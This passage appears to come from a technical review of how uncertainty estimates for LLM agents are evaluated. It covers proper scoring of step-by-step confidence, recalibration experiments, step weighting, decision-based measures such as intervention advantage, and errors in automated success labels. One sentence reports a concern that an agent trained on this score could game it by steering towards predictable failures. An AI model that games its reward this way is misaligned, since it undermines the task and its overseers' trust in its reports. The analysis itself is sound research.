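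Scoring the minimum has a similar flaw. If the chance of success rises from 0.5 at step 1 to 0.7 at step 2, the minimum of the honest reports is still 0.5, which adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score. An estimator that reports 1 at step 1 avoids this penalty, because the minimum is then the step 2 value. Scoring only the last value penalises neither an honest trace nor a false report at step 1. The table gives the expected Brier score for each combination, where lower is better.

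| Trace | Last | Mean | Minimum | Every step, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Falsely certain: 1.0, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Only the last column puts the honest trace alone in first place.

Scoring every step matters less if nobody acts on the probabilities before the run ends. A company that uses them only to accept or reject an agent's finished bookings needs one good probability per booking, and scoring the last value is enough to test it. The objection to scoring a single number applies when an evaluator presents the result as evidence about the confidence at each step.

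### The recalibration experiment

To test whether these distinctions matter in practice, Raghu and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on 90 τ²-Bench tasks from the airline, retail and telecom domains. Of the 201 runs that ended with a clear outcome, 44.3% succeeded. At each step the agent stated the probability that it would eventually solve the task, and most of its answers were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00.

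They then recalibrated these numbers with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success. They split the runs in half, fitted a curve on each half and applied it to the other, so that no run's outcome influenced its own new forecasts. On average, the curves lowered a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.33, 0.95 to 0.34 and 1.00 to 0.47.

| Forecast | AUROC | TPS, log | TPS, Brier (sign reversed) | Trajectory ECE |
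|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | −6.351 | 0.543 | 0.537 |
| After recalibration | 0.611 | −0.679 | 0.243 | 0.082 |
| Base rate for every run | 0.500 | −0.687 | 0.247 | 0.000 |

Recalibration improved log TPS by 5.67 nats, or about 43 standard errors by the paper's estimate. AUROC changed by about 0.010, or 0.3 standard errors. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have seen almost no difference between a forecast far worse than a constant and one slightly better than a constant.

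The figure of 43 standard errors seems too high. To produce an average gain of 5.67 nats, recalibration must have improved the failed runs by about 10.8 nats each and worsened the successful ones by about 0.8. With that difference between runs, the standard error over 201 independent runs would be about 0.41 nats, which makes the gain about 14 standard errors. Resampling steps as if they were separate runs, or holding the number of successes fixed, could produce a smaller standard error. Several runs also share each task, which would raise the standard error above 0.41. The gain is far larger than chance would explain under any of these calculations.

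#### Why AUROC changed at all

Raghu and colleagues explain that AUROC changed because they fitted two curves, one for each half of the runs. A single increasing curve would have kept all the runs in the same order and left AUROC unchanged. Each of the two curves keeps the order within its own half, but a confidence of 0.95 can become a slightly higher number in one half than in the other, so some pairs of runs from different halves switch order.

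A second possible reason is that the evaluator averages the step confidences in each run before computing AUROC, and recalibrating the steps can change the order of those averages even if every step uses the same curve. For example, a run with stated confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 1.00 has a lower mean than a run with 0.95 at all three steps. After recalibration, their equally weighted means are about 0.38 and 0.34, so the first run ranks higher.

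*LProp* (2026) avoids both problems. For each method, it fits one curve with a positive slope on separate development examples and applies it to a single risk score per example, which leaves the AUROCs exactly the same. In a comparable check, Raghu and colleagues fixed one ranking score per run and changed only the step forecasts used to compute TPS. AUROC therefore could not change, but log TPS still varied by 5.7 nats.

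#### What the experiment does not show

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on AUROC alone, but weak evidence that an evaluator needs to score every step, because the problem also showed up in two other measures. Trajectory ECE fell from 0.537 to 0.082, and the Brier score of one weighted average per run fell from 0.532 to 0.240.

In the paper's wider comparison of five estimators on τ²-Bench, StrategyQA and HotpotQA, before and after recalibration, the collapsed and step-by-step Brier scores also never rank two forecasts in opposite orders, to three decimal places. The recalibrated confidences on τ²-Bench range only from 0.33 to 0.47, so they can't change much within a run and little is lost by averaging them. The two-step example proves that collapsing a trace can reverse a comparison, but this doesn't happen anywhere in these data.

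TPS is an average over steps, so it can hide where a forecast goes wrong. Lin and colleagues found that fitting a single curve to all steps on HotpotQA did not remove the overconfidence at late steps. Raghu and colleagues also used one curve for all the steps in each half, so their forecasts could have the same fault even if the overall TPS were good. An evaluator has to look at the scores for each step separately to find it.

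### Confidence of 1.00 and the log score

When an agent states a confidence of 1.00 and the run fails, the log score is minus infinity, and a single such step makes the estimator's average minus infinity too. Raghu and colleagues therefore clip all forecasts to the range from 0.000001 to 0.999999 before scoring. The penalty for a failed run is then 2.3 nats at a confidence of 0.90, 3.0 at 0.95 and 13.8 at 1.00.

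The last of these numbers comes from the clipping rule, not from the agent, and it accounts for most of the result. If the other confidences in failed runs were all 0.90 or 0.95, an average of −6.351 implies that steps with a confidence of 1.00 made up nearly four-fifths of the weight in those runs. On that assumption, other clipping rules would have given roughly these results:

| 1.00 counts as | Cost of a failure | TPS before recalibration | Gain from recalibration |
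|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | −3.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.999999 (the paper's rule) | 13.8 | −6.35 | 5.67 |
| 0.999999999 | 20.7 | −9.3 | 8.7 |

The stated confidences scored much worse than the base rate in every row. The size of the gap is close to arbitrary, so it isn't comparable with a gap in nats from a study that clips differently.

The Brier score needs no clipping, because its penalty for any forecast is at most 1. The stated confidences had a Brier score of 0.543, more than twice the base rate's 0.247, and recalibration lowered it to 0.243. The Brier score thus supports the paper's verdict without depending on an arbitrary clipping threshold.

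Defenders of the log score can reply that confident errors should be penalized harshly. An agent that reports certainty gives its owner a reason to remove every safeguard, and a stated probability of 1.00 is false if the step fails even once. But models tend to state round numbers, and 1.00 may only mark the highest confidence a model reports. Scoring it as odds of a million to one interprets the number more literally than the model's training justifies.

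The choice between the two scores can determine which estimator ranks higher. The table shows the unadjusted forecasts for 1,529 HotpotQA runs. The "action" rows use only the tokens of the action the agent carried out, and the "full output" rows also include its reasoning.

| Estimator | Brier (lower is better) | Log (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, full output | 0.345 | −1.048 |
| Stated confidence | 0.356 | −2.642 |
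| Token probability, full output | 0.367 | −1.201 |
| Entropy, action | 0.388 | −2.135 |
| Token probability, action | 0.398 | −2.517 |

Stated confidence ranks second by the Brier score and last by the log score. Both scores are strictly proper, but this guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Two wrong forecasts can still be ranked differently, because the scores give different weight to extreme thresholds. After recalibration, both scores give the same order, with stated confidence last. An evaluator who wants to know which estimator carries more information should therefore recalibrate first, and report the unadjusted scores separately to show how well the estimators work for a user without labelled runs.

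### A small lead over the base rate

On τ²-Bench, recalibration corrected the scale of the agent's stated confidences, but the recalibrated confidences scored only 0.008 nats better than the base rate. Forecasting the base rate at every step scored −0.687, so the agent's new estimates at every step of every run removed about 1% of the uncertainty left by a constant forecast.

Even this lead is doubtful. With 201 runs, it could easily be chance. Another table in the paper's appendices lists −0.721 for complete runs with the same benchmark, score and weights, but doesn't name the estimator. If that figure is also for recalibrated stated confidence, the estimator did worse than the constant. Across all five estimators and all three benchmarks, the largest lead over the base rate after recalibration was only 0.011 nats, for stated confidence on StrategyQA.

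Those who favour ranking runs first and fitting the scale afterwards can cite this as support. About 100 runs per curve were enough to correct an enormous error in scale, but the corrected forecast still barely distinguished one run from another. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude from their ALFWorld runs that recalibration "cannot create discrimination".

Training an agent on a proper score can produce a similar result. Hathidara rewarded Qwen2.5-7B at every step with the Brier score of its confidence against the outcome of the run, the same target as in TPS. On ALFWorld, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054 across four versions of the reward. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant forecast of 0.057 would have scored 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate. The evidence that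 the agents' confidence carries real information is stronger in the first three steps, where the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, against 0.161 for the best constant forecast.

In a separate test on recorded WebShop runs, Hathidara compared six kinds of reward. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping intervals. The absolute-error reward, which is not proper, reached 0.839, and a reward based only on ranking reached 0.845. Whether the reward was proper therefore made little difference to the ranking. The comparison doesn't show whether the improper rewards also led to wrong probabilities, as theory predicts for absolute error, because AUROC measures only ranking.

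However, an evaluator who looked only at ranking would not have noticed the problem. AUROC was 0.62 even when the agent claimed near-certainty of success on runs that failed more often than not, and anyone who relied on those probabilities to skip checks would have lost money. AUROC also makes the recalibrated forecasts look more useful than they are. Their 0.61 suggests a modest but real ability, but by the log score they remove only about 1% of the uncertainty. A proper score measures miscalibration and weak ranking in the same unit. Comparing the score before and after recalibration, and with the score from forecasting the base rate, shows how much of each there is.

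### How much each step should count

Any fixed set of positive weights makes TPS strictly proper, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one set to another. But the choice can change how imperfect estimators rank. Suppose one estimator is off by 0.3 at the first of four steps, another is off by 0.3 at the last, and both are otherwise exact. With the default weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the early error adds 0.036 to the Brier loss and the late error adds 0.009. If the weights rise with each step, the second estimator has the larger loss.

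Raghu and colleagues weight early steps more by default because an early warning leaves more time to intervene. They suggest equal weights when every step matters equally and rising weights when late confidence is the main concern, and they want evaluators to choose the weights before scoring. The default gives little weight to the end of a long run. In a run of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 4% of the total. Lin and colleagues found Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld too high by 0.83 in those last ten steps, so an evaluator using the default weights could largely miss the worst miscalibration they measured.

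A more serious difficulty is that runs differ in length. Raghu and colleagues recompute the weights for each run so that they add up to 1. The weight of step 1 is then 2/(T + 1), where T is the run's final length. But nobody knows T at step 1, and it often depends on the outcome.

Suppose successful runs take four steps, failed runs take nine, and half of all runs succeed. Step 1 gets a weight of 0.4 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones. An honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected weighted Brier loss of 0.075 at that step, while a forecast of 2/3 has a loss of 0.067 because successful runs have twice the weight. The score therefore favours an overconfident forecast because of the weighting rule, not the scoring rule. Equal weights of 1/T, where T is the number of steps in the run, have the same flaw.

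Raghu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their theorem assumes a fixed length, and they suggest applying it separately to runs of each length. This doesn't restore the original target, because the success rate among runs of a given length can be far from q_1, and in the example it is either 0 or 1. The distortion is trivial compared with a gain of 5.67 nats, but it could matter for a lead of 0.008.

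One solution is to give each step number a fixed weight, whatever the length of the run. At step t the evaluator already knows that the run has lasted that long, so the weight adds no information about the outcome, and honest forecasts again get the best expected score. The checkpoint Brier score of Lin and colleagues is the simplest version, giving every forecast in the data the same weight.

Scoring every step gives long runs more weight, which is also a drawback of TC-ECE. An evaluator can limit this by scoring only a few early steps that nearly all runs reach, or by reporting the score at each step along with the number of runs still going.

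### Limits of the method and the evidence

TPS can compare estimators only on the same runs. A constant forecast equal to the agent's success rate has a Brier score of 0.25 if the agent succeeds half the time and 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, so a better score may reflect a better agent rather than a better estimator. Methods such as AUQ change the agent's behaviour, so a difference in their scores reflects both that change and the quality of the estimates. For the same reason, Raghu and colleagues advise against using TPS as a reward for training the agent itself. An agent could improve its score by steering towards situations where the outcome is easy to predict, including those where it is certain to fail.

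The theorem also assumes that a run either succeeds or fails. If a benchmark gives partial credit between 0 and 1, the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the expected credit. A run that is certain to complete half of the task and a run with an even chance of completing all or none of it should then both get a forecast of 0.5, although a company might treat them very differently. Raghu and colleagues leave graded outcomes to future work, but they extend TPS to runs that a step limit cuts off, which requires further assumptions.

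All their experiments use one model and one way of prompting it. The customer on τ²-Bench was a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. An agent that rarely stated 1.00 would show a much smaller gain from recalibration. Their companion paper, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, reports the same figures of 0.3 and 43 standard errors, so it adds no independent evidence. There appears to be no replication by another group or published reply to TPS yet. The closest parallel is the Llama experiment by Lin and colleagues, where recalibration also left a forecast no better than a constant.

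## The view that an estimate is as good as the decisions it improves

Ranking, calibration and proper scores all compare an estimate with how a run turned out, but they don't measure what anyone does with the estimate. A company uses an estimate to decide when its agent should stop, ask, retry a step or hand a booking to a person, and on this view the estimate is worth whatever those actions gain. Lin and colleagues argue that the key question is whether intervening now would change the outcome, not how likely the run is to fail. An estimator with a mediocre Brier score could therefore be more useful than one with a better score, if it is right at the few moments when help makes a difference.

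### Chow's rule for a single decision

The classic form of this idea is a rule that Chow published in 1970 for a classifier that may decline to answer. As Lin and colleagues state it, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs λ, which is less than 1/2. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Declining is cheaper when λ is below 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever

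p < 1 − λ

For the company with $300 errors and $100 checks, λ is 1/3 and the threshold is again 2/3. An estimator that reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.75 loses the company nothing, because both numbers are above 2/3. A proper score would still penalise the error, since it averages over all thresholds.

Chow's rule assumes that declining costs the same every time. Later work on "learning to defer" replaces this fixed cost with the expected loss of whoever takes over. If the company's staff make mistakes on 10% of the bookings they check, the expected cost of a check is $100 + 0.1 × $300 = $130, and the threshold falls to about 0.57. If staff can correct some bookings but not others, no single threshold is right for all of them.

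### Intervention advantage

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the quantity that settles the decision in that case. The advantage of an intervention i after a given prefix is

A_i = E[utility if i happens now | prefix] − E[utility if the agent continues | prefix]

Utility accounts for the downsides of intervening, so an advantage above zero means intervening is worthwhile. Lin and colleagues use nearly the same definition and credit it to a 2026 paper by Zhang and others.

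In an invented example, two booking runs each have a 40% risk of failure. A successful booking is worth 1, and asking a person subtracts 0.10. In run A, the agent can't tell which of two dates the customer means, and a person could find out. In run B, the airline's system keeps timing out, and a person can do little about it.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent continues | 0.60 | 0.60 |
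| Chance of success with help | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Cost of asking | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Advantage of asking | +0.25 | −0.05 |

A perfectly calibrated risk estimate gives both runs 40%, so any rule based on it has to treat them alike. Asking in both runs gains an average of 0.10 per run, asking in neither gains nothing, and asking only in run A gains an average of 0.125. Recalibration can't recover the 0.025 difference, because both runs would still get the same estimate.

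A run with a higher risk of failure does not always benefit more from asking for help. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.10. If help raises one run's chance of success from 0.10 to 0.15, asking results in a net loss of 0.05. If help raises another run's chance from 0.80 to 0.98, asking results in a net gain of 0.08.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the alternative has the same value in every run. The alternative's advantage then rises with the risk, so a threshold on risk is optimal. For agents, the value of the alternative varies with how much can still be undone. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person.

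The success probability q_t still matters on this view because, in the example, the advantage is the chance of success with help, minus q_t, minus the cost. An evaluator therefore needs both probabilities, and a proper score can test either one on runs where the corresponding action was taken.

### Predicting the effect of help instead of the failure

Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured how much utility is lost by acting on risk alone. They replayed ALFWorld runs by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B up to chosen prefixes and tried three actions from each: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Quitting had a utility of zero, and the utility of the other two was the task score minus penalties for the steps and the help. They trained predictors to choose an action from the prefix alone. Regret is the utility of the best action minus the utility of the one chosen, and they averaged it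 over 26 repetitions of the experiment.

| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Both utilities separately | 0.069 |

The first five predictors used the same 26 features, the same type of model and the same procedure for choosing thresholds, so their results differ because of what they learned to predict. Predicting the advantage worked less well than predicting the plain utility of handing over, because the difference between two actions doesn't show when to quit. When the advantage is near zero, both actions may succeed or both may fail, and the agent should quit only if both would fail.

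The failure score did fairly well on the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But when the score was above 0.7, the best action was to hand over in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%, and the score could not separate the two groups. In another test, Platt scaling cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change the score's regret.

The set-up favoured this result because the expert was close to ideal help and a failed run carried a far larger penalty than quitting. This made it useful to distinguish hopeless runs from those the expert could rescue. When the researchers limited the expert to two or three steps, only the predictor of both utilities still beat the failure score. The gains were also small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer.

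### An accurate critic that lowered success

Intervening can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the critic, to predict failure during a run. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its history. The table shows results for undoing actions on 100 HotpotQA questions, with the critic recalibrated for each agent.

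| Agent | Critic's AUROC | Critic's ECE | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 0.136 | 57% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 0.150 | 70% | 69% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 0.129 | 64% | 38% |

The critic was about equally well calibrated for all three agents, but only MiniMax collapsed. Vasudev and colleagues explain this by how each agent reacts to correction. They compare runs of the same tasks with and without the critic. If p is the agent's failure rate, r the share of its failures that become successes, and d the share of its successes that become failures, then

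change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The critic helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d). When an agent usually succeeds, the critic has few failures to correct and could turn many successes into failures. On ALFWorld, where Qwen succeeded on only 5.8% of tasks, the best version of the intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

An evaluator also has to separate the value of the estimate from the value of the intervention, which is impossible if the estimator is compared only with no intervention. On HotpotQA, Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the critic decided when to undo actions, and 49% when actions were undone at random equally often. So nearly all of the loss came from interrupting the agent at all, and on 100 questions the critic's two-point lead over random timing could easily be chance.

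### Knowing when to ask

Asking the user is the easiest intervention in many tasks, and it requires an estimate of what the user has left unspecified. Researchers often divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which no further information would remove, and an epistemic part, which comes from missing knowledge. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argued in a 2025 position paper that this division breaks down for interactive agents. In Matsnev's summary, a customer's unstated preference is irreducible if the agent must act now but reducible if it may ask a question, so the label depends on which actions the modeller allows. Kirchhof and colleagues call for estimates of such unstated details, for agents that learn by asking follow-up questions, and for explanations in words instead of a single number.

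The argument supports judging estimates by the decisions they improve, because the same confidence can call for different responses. An agent's confidence may be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and a clarifying question helps only when the request is vague. But the proposal makes evaluation harder, because no proper scoring rule applies to a written explanation. An evaluator would have to test whether readers make better decisions when they see the explanation.

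Matsnev tested the first part of the proposal. He removed details from half of the tasks in ALFWorld and WebShop, so that an agent might be told to put a mug "somewhere". The agent stated one number for its confidence in the action and another for how incomplete the request was. It had to ask for clarification if the second number reached 0.5. If it asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instructions and continued. A baseline agent could also ask but stated only one confidence. Five models attempted about 100 tasks each in both environments.

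The table gives averages over the models. F1 combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks in which it asked. The last row follows from the fact that half the tasks are incomplete.

| | ALFWorld F1 | ALFWorld success | WebShop F1 | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.39 | 41.2% | 0.18 | 10.0% |
| Separate number for the request | 0.68 | 37.3% | 0.46 | 10.3% |
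| Asking on every task | 0.67 | not tested | 0.67 | not tested |

The separate number greatly improved decisions about when to ask compared with the baseline, but an agent that asked every time would have scored about as well on ALFWorld and better on WebShop. The better decisions did not raise task success either. Success on ALFWorld fell overall, mostly because DeepSeek-v3.2 dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. The other four models rose from 38.0% to 40.9% on average, a small gain given 100 tasks per model.

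The request number's usefulness for deciding when to ask also differed from its ability to detect failure. With GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, 94% of the agent's questions were needed, but the average request number was barely different between failed and successful runs. On WebShop, the same model's request number was usually higher in failed runs, with an AUROC of 0.87 for detecting failure, but its F1 for asking was only 0.15. (The paper prints this AUROC as 0.127, apparently because its formula treats a high request number as a sign of success.) Someone who evaluated only failure detection would have wrongly concluded that the number was more useful for asking on WebShop than on ALFWorld.

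Asking an agent for an estimate can lower its success rate. Across all the benchmarks and models in the study, success averaged 28.6% with the simplest prompt and 27.0% with the prompt that asked for both numbers. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using their reasoning to consider whether the request was complete. The difference is small and has no error bars, but AUROC and calibration would not show even a large drop.

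### When to stop a web agent

Stopping is easier to evaluate than asking, because a recorded run shows what would have happened if the agent had continued. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 2,183 runs by five models on two benchmarks, one with live websites. Its monitor uses only information available to an outside observer. It counts repeated actions, loops and error messages, and queries the agent several times at each step to measure how much the agent's intentions, actions and expectations vary.

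The monitor reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.85 using both kinds of signal, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for the agents' stated confidence. Pan and colleagues then simulated a rule that stops runs early, with a limit on how many successful runs it could cut off, and report that the predictions were useful for this. With this limit, an owner doesn't have to set an explicit penalty for wrongly stopping a run, which may be hard to do.

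However, the labels don't quite fit the decision. Each prefix is labelled by whether the agent has already made the critical error that it never corrects, rather than by the final outcome, which avoids blaming good early steps for a later failure. A language model located these errors, and in a check of 150 runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of a human's. But someone deciding whether to stop needs to know the chance of success, and a monitor that correctly predicts failure on a hard task scores worse if the error hasn't happened yet. Shen and colleagues' restarts of software agents are another reason for caution, because the chance of success did not fall at most of the steps that judges named as mistakes.

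### The result depends on the costs

How much an estimate improves decisions depends on the penalties assumed. In the example of the two booking runs, the risk estimate loses value because the penalty for asking is 0.10. Asking would be worthwhile in both runs if the penalty were 0.02, and in neither if it were 0.40. At either of those penalties, an estimator that can't tell the runs apart would lead to the right decisions.

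In the ALFWorld experiment, the value of quitting was such an assumption. An owner who loses as much from an abandoned task as from a failed one has little reason to quit, and would gain less from knowing which runs are hopeless. An evaluator can plot each estimator's gain over a range of plausible values instead of choosing a single value. If one estimator is ahead across the whole range, the exact value doesn't affect which estimator is better.

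### The outcome that nobody sees

Once a person has helped with a booking, nobody can observe how that run would have ended without help. Running the same task once with help and once without is only a partial substitute, because an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next purely by chance.

Suppose an agent succeeds on every task with probability 0.6, and an intervention has no effect. Comparing two runs per task, one with the intervention and one without, would still show that 60% of the failures "recovered" and 40% of the successes were "disrupted". The net change is correctly zero, but both rates look like effects of the intervention.

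The same problem affects the rates that Vasudev and colleagues propose to measure in a pilot of 50 tasks before deployment. On ALFWorld, their pilot gave a recovery rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The agent's failure rate of 89% was above it, which correctly predicted a gain. But the percentages match 16 successes across three runs of each task, with nine of the 16 becoming failures, so the disruption rate alone has a standard error of about 12 points. Some of those nine runs would probably have failed on a second attempt even without the intervention. Running every task twice without it would show how much of each rate is due to chance.

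### Acting on an estimate changes the runs

Acting on an estimate also changes the data that later evaluations rely on. Suppose 40% of the bookings with a forecast of 0.40 succeed when the agent works alone. The company starts sending bookings with that forecast to its staff, who get 90% of them right. The new records show a 90% success rate for these bookings, so the estimator looks badly underconfident although it hasn't changed. If an engineer recalibrates it on these records, the forecast rises to 0.90, the agent handles the bookings alone again, and their success rate falls back to 40%.

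The forecast is for the agent working alone, but the new outcomes come from runs in which it had help, the same mismatch that arose with AUQ. An evaluator has to score each forecast only on runs of the kind it describes. After deployment, however, the company no longer has any unassisted runs with forecasts below its threshold, and it needs those runs to check whether the threshold is right.

An intervention can also affect the rest of the same run. Vasudev and colleagues found that, on HotpotQA, all of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. After one action was undone, the agent often abandoned its answer and searched unnecessarily, which triggered further interventions until the run reached its limit of three. The critic was trained on runs without interventions, so its AUROC is weak evidence of how well it predicts failure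 in runs it has already disturbed. The evidence for this problem is indirect, because the study did not measure the critic's accuracy on those runs.

### Random intervention and saved prefixes

One remedy is for the company to flip a coin whenever the estimator flags a run, to decide whether a person helps, and then compare the success rates of the two groups. This works with real customers and requires no restarts, but it is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70%, the company would need about 350 flagged runs in each group. With 20 flagged bookings a day, that takes five weeks, and about 35 customers end up with a failed booking that help would have prevented. The result is also an average over all flagged runs, so finding out which kinds of run benefit from help takes many more runs. Randomising only the runs close to the threshold would reduce the harm,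 but the company would learn nothing about the others.

The other remedy is to save a prefix and continue from it in several ways, as in the ALFWorld experiment. This compares actions from the same position but, like Shen and colleagues' restarts, isn't possible with live websites or human customers. It also requires at least one extra continuation per prefix for each intervention. Zhang, Wan and colleagues report that a quarter of the intervention branches kept 92% of the gain.

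Running only one continuation per action makes the measurement noisy and inflates regret. If continuing and handing over each succeed independently half the time, at least one succeeds in 75% of cases, so even the best possible rule, which succeeds in 50%, appears to have a regret of 0.25. The inflation is the same for every rule tested on the same continuations, so differences between rules remain valid. Repeating the continuations five times on 72 ALFWorld prefixes changed the best action for only 4.2% of the prefixes.

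Neither method shows how well a rule works when it makes every decision in a run and each decision affects what follows. To test that, an evaluator must fix the rule in advance and use it on new tasks. Zhang, Wan and colleagues did this on 300 tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when the rule called for help. The rule trained on the effects of intervening handed over 35% of the runs, and 45% of all runs succeeded. The rule based on failure risk handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The difference in success is about two standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The result applies to GPT-5.4 as the helper, so a company that uses human helpers would have to repeat the test with them.

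## When the label for success is wrong

Ranking, calibration, step-by-step scoring and tests of decisions all compare an estimate with an outcome Y supplied by a judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model. If the judge marks a failed booking as a success, an estimator that gave the booking a low probability of success scores worse than one that gave it a high probability.

Few researchers check how often the label for success is wrong. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published from 2020 to March 2026 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. People labelled the answers in only six of them. The other 61 (91%) used automated judges, and only 14 of those compared the judge with human labels.

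To judge answers, 26 papers used a language model, 19 used a measure of word overlap, 14 used exact or near-exact matching, and 11 used a measure of similarity in meaning. Some papers used more than one kind of judge, and Ilia and Aziz could not identify the kind used in seven papers. About 60% of the papers reported AUROC, the chance that a success gets higher confidence than a failure.

### Errors unrelated to confidence

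The mildest case is a judge whose mistakes have nothing to do with the estimator's confidence. Among the runs that really succeeded, the mislabelled ones then have the same spread of confidence as the others, and the same holds for the failures. If a is the share of wrong labels among runs marked as successes, and b the share among runs marked as failures, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

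The formula comes from counting pairs of one marked success and one marked failure. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both labels are right in 72% of pairs. In 2%, both are wrong, so the pair is reversed. In the remaining 26%, the two runs had the same true outcome, and the estimator can do no better than chance. A true AUROC of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.71.

Every estimator's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on average the estimators keep their order. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) calls the observed AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, although it adds that scores can move towards 0.5. More exactly, the order is unbiased and the values are too low. The gaps between estimators also shrink, so a true lead of 0.05 becomes 0.035 here, and an evaluator needs about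 twice as many runs to detect it.

The values of a and b depend on the agent as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true successes (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of true failures (its specificity). The table shows the AUROC measured with this judge's labels for three agents whose true AUROC is 0.80.

| True success rate | a | b | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
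| 50% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

For the agent that usually fails, two-thirds of the runs marked as successes are failures. A reader who compared the three observed values would conclude that the estimator works best for the middle agent, but it ranks runs equally well for all three.

The judge's errors also distort measured calibration. If runs with a given forecast succeed with probability q, the judge marks a fraction 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q of them as successes. It accepts 83% of runs with a correct forecast of 0.9 and 27% of those with a correct forecast of 0.1. An accurate estimator's high forecasts therefore look too high, and its low forecasts look too low.

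A strictly proper score does not protect against wrong labels, because it rewards the best forecast of whatever label it receives. Scoring every step would repeat the error at each step. In the earlier example of an agent with half hard and half easy tasks (true success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8), this judge would accept 34% of the hard runs and 76% of the easy ones. On the true outcomes, an estimator that reports 0.2 and 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.160, and one that reports 0.34 and 0.76 has a worse score of 0.171. On the judge's labels, the estimator that reports the true probabilities scores worse, at 0.214 against 0.203.

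The judge's errors also make tests of decisions less accurate. With this judge, any measured change in the success rate is 70% of the true change. Suppose asking a person is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.10. If asking raises it by 0.12, the company should ask, but it would measure a gain of only 0.084 and stop asking.

### Errors that depend on confidence

If the judge's mistakes are correlated with an estimator's confidence, they can also change how estimators rank. Suppose 100 successful runs and 100 failed ones are each half short and half long, so length carries no information about success. The judge labels every run correctly except 20 long successes, which it marks as failures. The runs marked as successes are then 50 short and 30 long, and those marked as failures are 50 short and 70 long. An estimator that bases its confidence only on length, and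 gives short runs more, has a true AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but an observed AUROC of 0.60. An estimator whose confidence is unrelated to length and whose true AUROC is 0.60 has an observed AUROC of 0.58, so it ranks below the useless one.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in question answering. A common metric for correctness there is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. The usual score combines the fraction of the answer's words that match with the same fraction for the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because one of its six words matches, so it counts as wrong under the usual threshold of 0.5.

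Some estimators also penalise long answers, because they use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.90 and a six-token answer gets 0.53. When ROUGE-L then marks a correct long answer as wrong, the estimator appears to have predicted an error.

The experiments covered eight estimators, four models, four datasets and seven judges. Changing only the judge changed the ranking of the estimators. Whole-answer probability shifted a lot in the ranking, as did perplexity, which corrects for length, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A baseline that used only the length of the answer was competitive with real estimators when the judge measured word overlap or similarity of meaning, but it came last when the judge was a language model.

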